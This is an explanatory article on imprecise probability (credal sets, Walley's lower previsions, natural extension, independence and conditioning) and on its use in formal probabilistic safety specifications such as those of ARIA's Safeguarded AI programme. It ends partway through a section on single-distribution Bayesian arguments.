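# Imprecise probability in formal languages for safety specifications

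## Probabilistic safety specifications and the two kinds of uncertainty in them

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution used in standard probability theory. It therefore gives two numbers for any event, the smallest and the largest probability that a distribution in the set assigns to it. It has long been used in robust statistics, economics and engineering, and *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) lists more recent uses in machine learning and the foundations of safe AI.

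Some researchers in that last field want to prove mathematically that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm. Such a proof needs a formal language, a notation with exact rules, so that a computer can check the argument. People would use this language to describe the system's surroundings, what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept. The language must also express what its users do not know. People disagree about whether a single probability distribution can represent all of that ignorance and, if it can't, what the disadvantages are of using a set of distributions, as imprecise probability does.

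### A specification from the Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a programme on proofs of this kind; according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, it has £59m behind it. The first programme director, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, gave this example of a specification:

```
E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V    Harmed(v)( WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) )
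              ∧  ¬Harmed(v)( WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) ) )   <   10⁻⁴
```

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. `WorldModel` is a mathematical description of the environment with a gap, `S`, for a controller. `S ↦ AIController` fills the gap with the AI system, and `S ↦ DoNothing` fills it with a controller that takes no action. The letter ω stands for one complete way all the unknowns could turn out, including the weather, hardware faults and what bystanders do. Given a controller and ω, the model yields a trajectory, which is one history of the environment. `Harmed(v)` is a yes-or-no test of whether the individual v is harmed in a trajectory, and V is the set of individuals the specification covers. The symbols ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "and" and "not".

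So the large bracket is true for a given ω if at least one person is harmed when the AI runs but would not have been harmed, in that same ω, had the AI done nothing. The E in front is an expectation, an average over the values of ω. A true bracket counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so the average is the probability that the bracket is true. That probability must stay below one in ten thousand.

The specification compares each person's risk with what it would be if the AI did nothing, so it limits only the harm that the AI adds, and harm that the AI prevents does not offset it. Suppose that without the AI, person A comes to harm with probability 0.01. If the AI changes nothing for A or anyone else, the probability of added harm is 0 and the specification holds. If a different AI always protects A but injures person B with probability 0.001, total harm falls tenfold, but the specification fails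 because 0.001 is ten times the limit.

The inequality has meaning only relative to a world model, and believing it requires a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. The *world model* describes the dynamics of the environment. The *specification* formally states what must hold in that model, usually an upper bound on the probability of harm. The *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err towards including too many possibilities. It can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models, so the definition does not settle whether to use one distribution or many.

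Dalrymple adds the *proof certificate*, a record that accompanies an answer and lets a very simple program confirm that the answer is right. A powerful AI that nobody trusts can then do the hard work of searching for the proof, since only the checker has to be reliable. The certificate does not show that the world model is correct, so Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the models, in a language that both people and proof tools can read.

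### Chance and Knightian uncertainty

The expression ω∼Ω, "ω drawn from Ω", assumes that Ω comes with a probability distribution, since otherwise one cannot draw from Ω or average over it. This assumption is unproblematic for some unknowns, such as a fair coin, which lands heads with probability one half, or a standard component, whose failure rate can be estimated from long records. For other unknowns, nobody has a probability to assign. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*.

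Liell-Cock and Staton build the contrast into a small programming language with two commands. The first draws a ball from an urn that holds one ball marked "true" and one marked "false", and then puts it back, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. The second draws from a non-empty urn of such balls whose number and proportions are unknown. Each use of the second command takes a fresh urn, so repeating it doesn't teach a person the proportions in any urn, whereas tossing a single coin of unknown bias a thousand times would teach them a good deal about its bias.

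Daniel Ellsberg's urn example from 1961 has both kinds of uncertainty. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3. The probability of drawing a green ball is between 0 and 2/3, depending on how many of the 60 are green.

Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, point out that no single distribution can justify this preference. Red has probability 1/3, so if someone prefers it because it is likelier than either other colour, then P(green) and P(blue) must each be below 1/3. Their sum is then below 2/3, but the urn makes it exactly 2/3. This does not show that the preference is wise, only that people who have it are tracking something that one distribution leaves out,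 namely that they know the odds for red but not for green or blue.

### Credal sets and their bounds

A *distribution* p over a finite set of outcomes, such as the three colours, gives each outcome x a non-negative number p(x), and these numbers add up to 1. The probability p(A) of an event A is the sum of p(x) over the outcomes in A. The *expectation* of a quantity f, such as the payout of a bet, is its probability-weighted average, which is the sum of p(x)·f(x) over all outcomes.

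With three outcomes every distribution is a point in a triangle. A corner stands for certainty of one colour, and a point's height above the opposite side is the probability of that colour. Since the urn fixes P(red) at 1/3 and leaves the rest open, the possible distributions lie on a horizontal line a third of the way up:

```
          R
         / \
        /   \
       /     \
      *===o===*        P(red) = 1/3
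     /         \
    G-----------B
```

The left end of the line represents the urn with 60 green balls, where the probabilities of red, green and blue are (1/3, 2/3, 0). The right end represents the urn with 60 blue balls, where they are (1/3, 0, 2/3). The circle in the middle marks equal probabilities for all three colours, the distribution a person would choose if they insisted on a single one and had no reason to favour green over blue.

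A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of distributions, all of them treated as possible. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own boundary. The urn allows only 61 compositions, from 0 to 60 green balls, so the line contains many distributions that no such urn has. Including them doesn't change the bounds on any probability or expectation, because these vary linearly along the line. Their extreme values are therefore at the two ends, which both correspond to possible urns.

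For a credal set K, the *lower probability* of an event is the smallest p(A) for any p in K, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

```
lower P(A) = min { p(A) : p ∈ K }        upper P(A) = max { p(A) : p ∈ K }
```

The lower probability of A equals 1 minus the upper probability that A does not happen. Ellsberg's urn has the following lower and upper probabilities.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
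|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| green | 0 | 2/3 |
| blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| green or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last row shows why the set is worth keeping. The probabilities of green and blue add up to exactly 2/3, but adding their separate intervals gives 0 to 4/3, which is useless. The set gives the exact value because it retains the fact that more green means less blue. Bayes' rule also extends to such sets, with complications about coherence and conditioning.

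### When a system passes

When a specification uses a set of distributions instead of a single one, harm has a lower and an upper probability, and the specification needs a rule for deciding whether a system passes. Here, a system passes when the upper probability of harm is at or below the threshold. Since the upper probability is the largest that any distribution in the set gives, a system that passes meets the threshold under every distribution in the set.

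The ARIA programme had something close to this rule from the start. Besides the formula above, Dalrymple described a guarantee he would prefer to testing, in which the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most some percentage p for every initial condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. This is the same as requiring the largest of those probabilities to be at most p. His formula uses a strict "less than" where the rule uses "at or below", and there is a small technical reason to prefer "at or below". A family of probabilities can approach a threshold without reaching it, and closing the set then adds a member exactly on the threshold. Adding that member would change the result under the strict version but not under the rule.

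In a hypothetical example of this rule, a controller causes harm only if a certain fault occurs, which has a known probability of 1 in 8,000, and an operator then responds badly. The probability of a bad response is completely unknown, so the probability of harm lies between 0 and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the system fails because the upper probability is too high. An analyst who put the probability of operator error at one half would have computed 0.625 × 10⁻⁴ and passed the system. The system could still pass without anyone finding the true error rate, because a fairly weak bound on it is enough. If someone can show that operators respond badly at most 80 per cent of the time, the upper probability drops to exactly 10⁻⁴ and the system passes.

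A system can therefore fail this rule for two reasons. If the lower probability exceeds the threshold, the system is too dangerous under every distribution in the set. If the threshold falls between the lower and upper probabilities, nobody has shown that the system is unsafe, but the rule rejects it because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe.

A verifier that cannot compute the upper probability exactly may instead use a *sound bound*, which is never more favourable to the system than the true value. The verifier may then reject a system that should pass, but it never accepts one that should fail. Dalrymple (2024), in a revised *Safeguarded AI*, loosened the requirement for a sound bound. He added adversarial minimisation to the operations that a specification language should express, and he allowed verification methods that search for the worst way to resolve the unknowns, alongside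 methods that prove a sound bound. If a search finds a resolution with too much harm, the system fails, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system is safe, because it may have missed one.

The counterfactual half of the formula raises a further difficulty when some unknowns are Knightian. Suppose that a bystander's decision, for which nobody has a probability, determines whether person A is harmed, and that the AI under test does nothing. The AI should pass, and it does if the bystander's decision is the same in both halves of the formula, because A is then harmed in both or in neither and the probability of added harm is 0. But if the language treats the decision as a separate unknown each time the world model runs, in one admissible case the bystander harms A in the first run and spares A in the second. The upper probability of added harm is therefore 1, even though the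 AI did nothing. Dalrymple's formula rules this out by using the same ω in both halves. Any language that replaces his single distribution with a set must preserve that sharing, so it must let users specify when two unknowns are the same.

### One calculus inside another

Some researchers who work on these languages think ordinary probability is enough. They lose little by using a language for imprecise probability if it contains the language for ordinary probability as a *sub-calculus*. A *calculus* here is a set of programs, a meaning for each program, and a set of equations specifying which programs are interchangeable. One calculus is a sub-calculus of another if its programs keep their meanings and equations in the larger one.

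In an ordinary probabilistic language, a program that tosses two fair coins and reports whether they match is equal to a program that tosses one fair coin. A language with Knightian unknowns contains the ordinary one only if a user can still swap these two programs. The meanings of ordinary programs are simple to include, because a single distribution p is a credal set with one member, and its lower and upper probabilities coincide.

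In the Haskell library that Liell-Cock and Staton published in 2026, each program's type lists the Knightian unknowns that the program uses. A program with an empty list is an ordinary probabilistic program. The function that computes one exact probability for each outcome accepts only such programs, and the compiler rejects its use on any others. The mathematical framework in their 2024 paper likewise has an ordinary probabilistic language at its base, made up of the programs that use no unknowns.

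A larger language can contain an ordinary probabilistic language without keeping all of its properties. In an ordinary probabilistic language, any two steps that do not use each other's results can run in either order. In the larger language, this remains true of steps that only toss coins of known bias. Liell-Cock and Staton report that, for the standard construction with convex sets of distributions, it does not hold in general for steps that involve Knightian unknowns.

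### What ARIA asked for in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a modelling language general enough to include existing ones, from differential equations to Markov processes. It was to represent both probabilistic (Bayesian) and nondeterministic (Knightian) uncertainty "within one monad". A monad is a uniform rule for sequencing computations with effects such as random choice, so this one would have to combine steps whose outcomes have known probabilities with steps whose probabilities are unknown. A footnote named three candidates, all of which use convex sets.

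He explains in an appendix to the revised thesis why he does not use probability alone. Some spaces of possibilities that a safety model has to consider come with no probability measure. They may not even have a natural notion of size, without which "all possibilities equally likely" has no definite meaning. This argument shows only that the mathematics does not supply a distribution. A defender of single distributions can reply that the modeller should then choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

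The programme has since changed course. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which replaced the original thesis in May 2026, explains that AI had progressed faster than the programme expected and that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. ARIA moved £18m from fine-tuning machine-learning models to the mathematical tools and made cybersecurity the first area of application.

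Ammann still asks for a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" but no longer says that a single monad must host both. This allows designs that a strict reading of the 2024 text would have excluded. The formula with its 10⁻⁴ is gone, but her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

She also describes a plan to extend the tools from deterministic models to probabilistic and then imprecise probabilistic ones. This is an ambition for a programme that ends in late 2027, and imprecise models come last. The programme's first applications also have less need for them. A proof that an operating-system kernel does what its designers intended usually involves no probabilities, let alone sets of them. The need is clearer in fields that Ammann expects the work to reach later, such as epidemiology and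 climate modelling, where she thinks uncertain causal structure may call for richer representations of uncertainty.

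## The case for sets of probability distributions

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued for sets of probabilities from the 1970s onwards, thought that a modeller who has no probability for an unknown may be wrong to choose one. He argued that people who decline to give a number may know their own minds, and may have concluded that on their evidence any definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

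The statistician Peter Walley developed this idea into a full mathematical theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains that the theory makes two separate demands on a reasoner, whose judgements must fit together and must also fit the evidence. Suppose tests show that a safeguard fails at most once in 100 uses. An engineer who records a failure probability of exactly 0.005 meets the first demand, since no contradiction follows, but not the second, because the tests don't support such an exact figure. Recording the probability as "between 0 and 0.01" meets both demands.

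People interpret these sets in different ways. Some assume that one distribution is correct and that the set contains the candidates not yet ruled out, as in sensitivity analysis. Walley does not assume that a correct distribution exists. Neither do De Cooman and Zaffalon in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, although they note that many of their results hold under either interpretation. The difference hardly matters for an upper bound on the probability of harm, but it matters more when new evidence arrives.

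### Prices for gambles

Walley starts from prices rather than sets. A *gamble* f is an uncertain reward that pays f(ω) if the outcome is ω. A person's *lower prevision* for f is their highest acceptable buying price, meaning that they would pay any smaller amount. Their *upper prevision* is their lowest acceptable selling price. Bruno de Finetti, on whose account of probability Walley builds, required the two to be equal, so that each person has one fair price for every gamble. Walley allows a gap between them, and at prices inside the gap the person may decline both to buy and to sell.

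An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lower and upper previsions, in pounds, of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A cautious person would pay nothing for a ticket on green in Ellsberg's urn and would sell one only for 67p or more.

Miranda illustrates the rules for such prices with a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 euros and wins at most 10,000. His prices incur a *sure loss* because he loses money whatever colour he draws.

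He then lowers his buying price for the second prize to 4,000 and says he would sell it for 6,000 but not for less. No combination of these bargains guarantees a loss, but the prices are still inconsistent. Buying the first prize for 5,000 changes his wealth by 5,000, 0 or −5,000 euros for green, red and black. Selling the second for 5,000 changes it by 5,000, 0 or −4,000, which is at least as good in every case. Since he accepts the first bargain, he should accept the second, so his selling price of 6,000 is too high. A set of prices is *coherent* if combining some of them never justifies a higher buying price or a lower selling price for another.

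In symbols, both conditions must hold for every finite list of gambles and all multipliers λ ≥ 0:

```
no sure loss:   max over ω of   Σᵢ λᵢ [ fᵢ(ω) − lower P(fᵢ) ]                              ≥ 0

coherence:      max over ω of   Σᵢ λᵢ [ fᵢ(ω) − lower P(fᵢ) ]  −  λ₀ [ f₀(ω) − lower P(f₀) ]  ≥ 0
```

A theorem connects these prices to credal sets. Take all the distributions p whose expectations respect the stated prices, so that E_p(f) is at least lower P(f) for every priced gamble f. The prices are coherent exactly when this set K has at least one member and

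```
lower P(f) = min { E_p(f) : p ∈ K }      for every priced gamble f.
```

Someone who only requires their buying and selling prices for gambles to be coherent still behaves as if they had a set of probability distributions. When the prices cover all gambles, each coherent system of prices corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set of distributions.

The theory uses gambles rather than events because bounds on events can lose information when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose a machine can develop fault A, fault B or neither, and we know only that A is at least as likely as B. A gamble that wins 1 if A occurs and loses 1 if B occurs then has a lower prevision of 0. If we express the same knowledge as bounds on events, all that remains is that B has probability at most 1/2. That bound also allows a distribution in which A has probability 0 and B has probability 1/2, which gives the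 gamble an expectation of −1/2. A safety specification that weights harms by severity is a gamble of this kind, so bounds on the separate harms may not be enough to evaluate it.

Coherence alone is a weak requirement, as Walley accepted. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every uncertain event are coherent, and so is an invented single distribution. The argument for sets therefore rests mainly on the external demand that probabilities conform to the evidence, and a modeller cannot use a theorem to check whether they have met it. The mathematics provides a way to write down partial evidence and work out its consequences without adding to it.

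### Natural extension

A modeller will usually have bounds on a few quantities and want a bound on another. The *natural extension* is the most cautious answer that coherence allows, and on a finite set of outcomes a linear program computes it:

```
minimise     Σ_ω p(ω) f(ω)
subject to   Σ_ω p(ω) fᵢ(ω) ≥ lower P(fᵢ)     for each stated bound i
             Σ_ω p(ω) = 1   and   p(ω) ≥ 0
```

The program searches the whole credal set for the distribution that makes f worth least. Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual searches for the highest price that earlier commitments already justify:

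```
maximise     α
subject to   f(ω) − α ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ [ fᵢ(ω) − lower P(fᵢ) ]     for every ω,   with λᵢ ≥ 0
```

Jack has buying prices of 5,000 and 4,000 euros for the two prizes, and the host offers a third that pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Subtracting a fifth of his net gain from buying the second prize at 4,000 euros leaves 2,800 for green, 2,800 for red and 3,000 for black, so he should be willing to pay up to 2,800 for the new prize. He need not pay more, because an urn with 20 per cent green balls and 80 per cent red ones is consistent with both of his earlier prices and makes the new prize worth exactly 2,800 on average.

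The dual's multipliers can serve as a proof certificate of the kind Dalrymple wants, since a verifier only has to substitute them and compare two numbers for each outcome. Reversing the signs in the same pair of programs gives an upper bound on harm.

If the stated bounds contradict each other, no distribution satisfies them all, so the credal set is empty and the natural extension is infinite. A verifier that doesn't check for this would pass any system, since every distribution in an empty set meets every threshold. Miranda therefore tells users to check for sure loss before computing anything else. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, show that this check is itself a linear program, which determines whether any distribution satisfies all the bounds. They compared three standard solution methods and found no tangible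 difference on small problems. On large ones, their improved version of the primal-dual method ran at least three times faster than the others.

### Two safeguards

Suppose an AI system causes harm only if a monitor and a shutdown switch both fail on the same occasion. Tests show that each fails with probability at most 0.01, and nobody has studied whether they tend to fail together. The four possible outcomes are that both fail, only the monitor fails, only the switch fails, or neither fails.

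The monitor and the other component each fail with probability at most 0.01. With no assumption about dependence, the upper probability that both fail is also 0.01. It cannot be higher, because the monitor fails whenever both fail, or lower, because the two might share a power supply and always fail together. If the failures are independent, the upper probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With the same test results, the system therefore meets a threshold of 10⁻⁴ if independence is assumed and misses it by a factor of 100 otherwise.

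Independence has a less clear meaning for credal sets than for single distributions. Under a single distribution, two variables are independent if their joint probabilities are the products of their marginal probabilities. Provided that no conditioning event has probability zero, this is equivalent to saying that learning the value of one variable doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Miranda explains that the two conditions are not equivalent for credal sets, so there are several notions of independence.

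Under *strong independence*, the modeller multiplies each distribution for the monitor by each distribution for the switch and forms the smallest convex set that contains the products. *Epistemic irrelevance* of the monitor to the switch means that learning what the monitor does leaves the bounds for the switch unchanged. The switch's failure probability may still depend on what the monitor does, as long as it stays between 0 and 0.01 in both cases.

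| Assumption | Upper probability that both fail | Upper probability that exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| the monitor is epistemically irrelevant to the switch | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| strong independence | 0.0001 | 0.0198 |

The right-hand column shows where the notions differ. With no assumption, the two failures might never coincide, so their probabilities sum to 0.02. Under irrelevance, the worst case is a switch that never fails when the monitor has failed but fails with probability 0.01 when the monitor has worked, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Strong independence does not let the switch vary in this way, which gives 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. These differences are tiny, and both notions give the same bound on joint failure, which determines whether the system passes. The engineers therefore mainly need to decide whether they can defend any kind of independence.

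They can also defend an intermediate assumption. If they can show only that the switch fails at most half the time when the monitor has failed, the upper probability of joint failure is 0.005. Under this assumption, the probability of both failing is at most half the probability of the monitor failing. That constraint is linear, so it can be added to the linear program for natural extension. Full independence cannot be added, because it sets one unknown probability equal to the product of two others.

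Irrelevance can hold in only one direction, but *epistemic independence* requires it in both. In an example of Miranda's, a person draws from an urn with one red and one green ball, and the colour decides which of two further urns they draw from next. Each contains two green balls, one red ball and two of unknown colour. The colour of the first ball doesn't change the probability bounds for the second. But if the second ball is green, the probability that the first was green goes from exactly 1/2 to anything between 1/3 and 2/3. Statisticians call this widening dilation, and critics of credal sets cite it as an objection to them.

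Strong independence can be the wrong choice even for draws that don't influence each other. Miranda describes two urns, each with one red ball, one green ball and a third of unknown colour, where the third ball has the same colour in both. The probability of drawing red from the first urn and green from the second is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 whichever colour it is. A modeller who assumed strong independence would let the unknown balls differ and report an interval from 1/9 to 4/9. This interval is correct but wider than necessary, because the model omits the fact that the unknown balls match. The same problem arose with the bystander in the do-nothing comparison.

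Convexity also requires a set to include mixtures in which two safeguards do not fail independently, even when they do in the distributions being mixed. For example, neither safeguard ever fails in one distribution, and each fails independently with probability 0.01 in another. In an equal mixture of the two, each safeguard fails with probability 0.005 and both fail with probability 0.00005, twice what independence would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a puzzle for Levi, who wanted belief states to be convex because he regarded mixtures as possible compromises between conflicting opinions. The puzzle does not affect a bound on harm, because adding mixtures to a set leaves its bounds unchanged, as with Ellsberg's urn.

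### Learning from evidence

When a person learns that an event B has happened, the natural step is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then take the smallest and largest results. Walley derives this from prices. Imagine an agreement to buy f at price μ that both sides cancel if B does not happen. The conditional lower prevision lower P(f | B) is the price at which this agreement is only just acceptable, so it solves the equation

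```
lower P( I_B · (f − μ) ) = 0
```

for μ, where I_B is 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise. This is the *generalised Bayes rule*. If the lower probability of B is above zero, the equation has exactly one solution, and it equals the smallest conditional expectation that Bayes' rule gives for any distribution in the set.

Users have to calculate with the whole set, since dividing one bound by another can give wrong answers. In Miranda's three-horse race, the lower probabilities of winning are 0.1 for horse a, 0.25 for b and 0.3 for c, and for the pairs they are 0.4 for a or b, 0.6 for a or c, and 0.7 for b or c. If c then drops out, the lower probability of a becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, because the set includes a distribution in which a has probability 0.1 and b has 0.4. Dividing the original lower probability of a by that of "a or b" would give 0.25, which is too high.

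A variant of the two-child problem by Liell-Cock and Staton shows what the rule does with a missing prior. In the usual version a family has two children, at least one of them is a boy, and the probability that both are boys is 1/3. In the variant, one child is human and a boy with probability 1/2, while the other comes from an interstellar adoption scheme and nobody can assign a probability to its sex. Call the unknown probability that this child is a boy q. Then

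```
P(both are boys)             = q/2
P(at least one is a boy)     = (1 + q)/2
P(both | at least one)       = q/(1 + q)
```

As q goes from 0 to 1, the answer goes from 0 to 1/2, so the result is the interval [0, 1/2]. The textbook answer of 1/3 corresponds to q = 1/2. When q = 0, the adopted child is certainly a girl, so the two cannot both be boys. When q = 1, the adopted child is certainly a boy, so the evidence gives no information about the human child.

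The calculation uses the same q whether the human child is a boy or a girl, so it assumes that the two children's sexes are independent. Without that assumption, the adopted child could be a boy exactly when the human child is one. "At least one boy" would then imply two boys, and the interval would be [0, 1]. As with the safeguards, much of the answer's precision comes from an assumption about dependence.

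De Cooman and Zaffalon give a more practical case. One patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test detects it without error, but one patient's result is missing. The probability that this patient is healthy stays at 0.99 only if results go missing equally often for healthy and sick patients. If nobody knows why results go missing, they might do so only for the sick or only for the healthy, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Learning about the cause can narrow this range. If the clinic can show that sick patients' results go missing at most ten times as often as healthy patients' results, the upper probability of disease falls to about 0.09. Gaps in an AI system's logs pose the same problem, since whatever caused a fault may also have stopped the logging.

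An unknown mechanism does not always widen the range of probabilities. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host then opens another that hides a goat. When both remaining doors hide goats, the host can open either, and how he chooses is unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton treat that choice as Knightian and find that a contestant who always switches wins with probability exactly 2/3. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, however the host chooses.

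### When the evidence may have had probability zero

The generalised Bayes rule applies only when the evidence has a lower probability above zero. For the two safeguards, the tests put the monitor's failure probability between 0 and 0.01, so the event "the monitor failed" has a lower probability of 0. If operators see the monitor fail, they therefore can't use the rule to work out how likely the switch is to fail as well.

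Natural extension again gives the most cautious coherent answer, which here is the uninformative interval [0, 1] for the switch's failure probability, even if the model assumes strong independence. *Regular extension* discards the distributions that gave the evidence probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Under strong independence it gives [0, 0.01], the same as before the monitor failed. With no assumption about dependence it also gives [0, 1], because every failure of the monitor might come with a failure of the switch.

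*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) contains a starker example, a coin that either always lands on heads or always lands on tails, though nobody knows which. After one toss lands on heads, regular extension assigns probability 1 to heads on the next toss. Natural extension assigns it the interval [0, 1], because heads on the first toss had lower probability 0.

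Natural extension is also unstable here. If the engineers raise the lower bound on each safeguard's failure probability from 0 to one in a billion, the evidence has positive lower probability and the two methods agree. This change, which no test could detect, lowers the switch's upper probability of failure from 1 to 0.01.

If one distribution is correct and there are finitely many outcomes, regular extension is clearly the better choice, because any distribution that gave the observed event probability zero has turned out to be wrong and should be dropped. De Cooman and Zaffalon also think regular extension suits this reading. Someone who denies that a correct distribution exists needs a further principle to justify regular extension, namely that they should accept every gamble whose lower prevision is at least zero and whose upper prevision is above zero. Both methods are coherent, so the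 designer of a specification language has to choose between them on other grounds.

Continuous quantities cause problems for both. Under a two-dimensional normal distribution, every exact value of the first coordinate has probability zero, yet given that value, the second coordinate still has a normal distribution. Regular extension cannot recover this distribution, because the upper probability of the evidence is also zero. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) uses this example to argue for recording the set of gambles a person finds desirable, rather than only the prices. Two such sets can give the same prices and still have different implications after an event of probability zero.

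### Simpler ways to describe a credal set

A general credal set can take many linear constraints to write down, so practitioners often use simpler descriptions, each of which can define only some credal sets.

| Representation | What the modeller supplies | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a lower and an upper probability for each event | a part that fails with probability at most 0.01 | one fault being at least as likely as another |
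| P-box | two curves that enclose the cumulative distribution of a number | bounds on the chance that a stopping distance exceeds any given limit | the shape of the distribution between the curves, or how two quantities depend on each other |
| Belief function | non-negative weights on sets of outcomes, adding up to 1 | Ellsberg's urn | the three-horse race |
| Contamination | one distribution, and a share δ of probability that could go anywhere | a model that is right except in a fraction δ of cases | exact odds for red alongside unknown odds for green |
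| Distance ball | one distribution, and a maximum distance from it | a model that is nearly right everywhere | exact odds for red alongside unknown odds for green |

In a belief function, the lower probability of an event is the total weight on its subsets. For Ellsberg's urn, the belief function puts a weight of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the pair "green or blue", without dividing the 2/3 between the two colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of distributions. The converse is false. The lower probabilities in the horse race are coherent, but the weights on single horses and on pairs would have to add up to 1.05, leaving −0.05 for the set of all three, and a belief function does not allow negative weights.

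Contamination and distance balls are convenient because the modeller needs only one distribution and one number, but they have an awkward consequence for strict safety thresholds. If p₀ is the modeller's distribution, the contamination model that Nakharutai and colleagues call a linear-vacuous mixture has the lower prevision

```
lower P(f) = (1 − δ) · E_p₀(f) + δ · min f
```

and the upper probability of harm is therefore (1 − δ) · p₀(harm) + δ. This is never less than δ, however safe the system looks under p₀. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, no system that could conceivably cause harm will pass unless the modeller can defend a δ of 10⁻⁴ or less for the whole world model. A ball of radius r has the same floor if the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

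Modellers can avoid the floor by applying contamination to the parts of a model instead of the whole. If each of the two safeguards works perfectly under p₀ and has its own δ of 0.01, its failure probability lies between 0 and 0.01, and strong independence again reduces the upper probability of joint failure to 10⁻⁴. The system then passes with a δ a hundred times larger, but only if the engineers can justify assuming that the safeguards are independent.

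## The case for a single probability distribution

Precise Bayesians, who support using a single distribution, can agree that the evidence about an unknown is often thin, but they deny that this is a reason to withhold a probability. Someone has to approve or refuse a system, and on their view a person who makes such choices consistently already acts as if some probability were correct. They would rather state that probability explicitly so that others can criticise it.

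### Bets, forecasts and rankings

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) compares two arguments that de Finetti gave for this view. In the first, a bookmaker posts one price per event for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and an opponent decides whether the bookmaker buys or sells at that price. Suppose the bookmaker posts 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. The opponent sells him both tickets for 1.30, and exactly one pays 1, so the bookmaker loses 0.30 whether or not it rains. Prices avoid every sure loss of this kind exactly when they equal the tickets' expected payouts under some probability distribution.

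The second argument relies on the accuracy of forecasts and doesn't require an opponent. The *Brier score* penalises a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for no rain receive a total penalty of 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it stays dry. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 receive lower penalties in both cases, 0.605 and 0.405. Whenever forecasts don't fit a probability distribution, some other forecasts have a lower total penalty in every case, which is never true of forecasts that do fit one.

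A third argument starts from preferences. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person can rank all the available acts, and the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, then the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single distribution, where *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Mathematicians call this kind of result a *representation theorem*.

Each argument relies on an assumption that a supporter of credal sets would reject. De Finetti's betting argument requires a single price for buying and selling, which Walley's theory does not. Savage's theorem assumes that a person can rank any two acts, but someone who will neither buy nor sell at a given price has declined to do so. Bradley's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, which defends imprecise probabilities, criticises the betting, representation and accuracy arguments. The better argument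 for a single distribution is that a modeller can express a great deal with one.

### A prior over models

A precise Bayesian who is unsure of a probability treats it as another unknown and assigns a probability distribution to its possible values. The modeller lists the candidate models, gives them weights, called the *prior*, and updates these weights using Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

How far a probability moves with new evidence reflects the modeller's ignorance, which largely answers the complaint that a single distribution cannot separate ignorance from chance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely. Both have probability 1/2 of landing heads on the first toss. After each lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 11/12 for the other.

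But it appears only when the same unknown recurs. Liell-Cock and Staton use a fresh urn for each draw, so there is nothing to learn from earlier draws, and a prior that treats "true" and "false" alike makes each draw identical to a fair coin toss.

Now suppose that a component fails with probability 0.0001 per use under one model and 0.01 under another, and the modeller gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The probability that it fails on its next use is

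```
0.99 × 0.0001  +  0.01 × 0.01  =  0.000199
```

The component comfortably passes a limit of 0.001, even though it would exceed that limit tenfold under the worse model. For a single use, the precise Bayesian needs only this average. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* cites a 1989 result by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen that a diagnostic system processing one case should ignore the uncertainty about each probability and use the mean.

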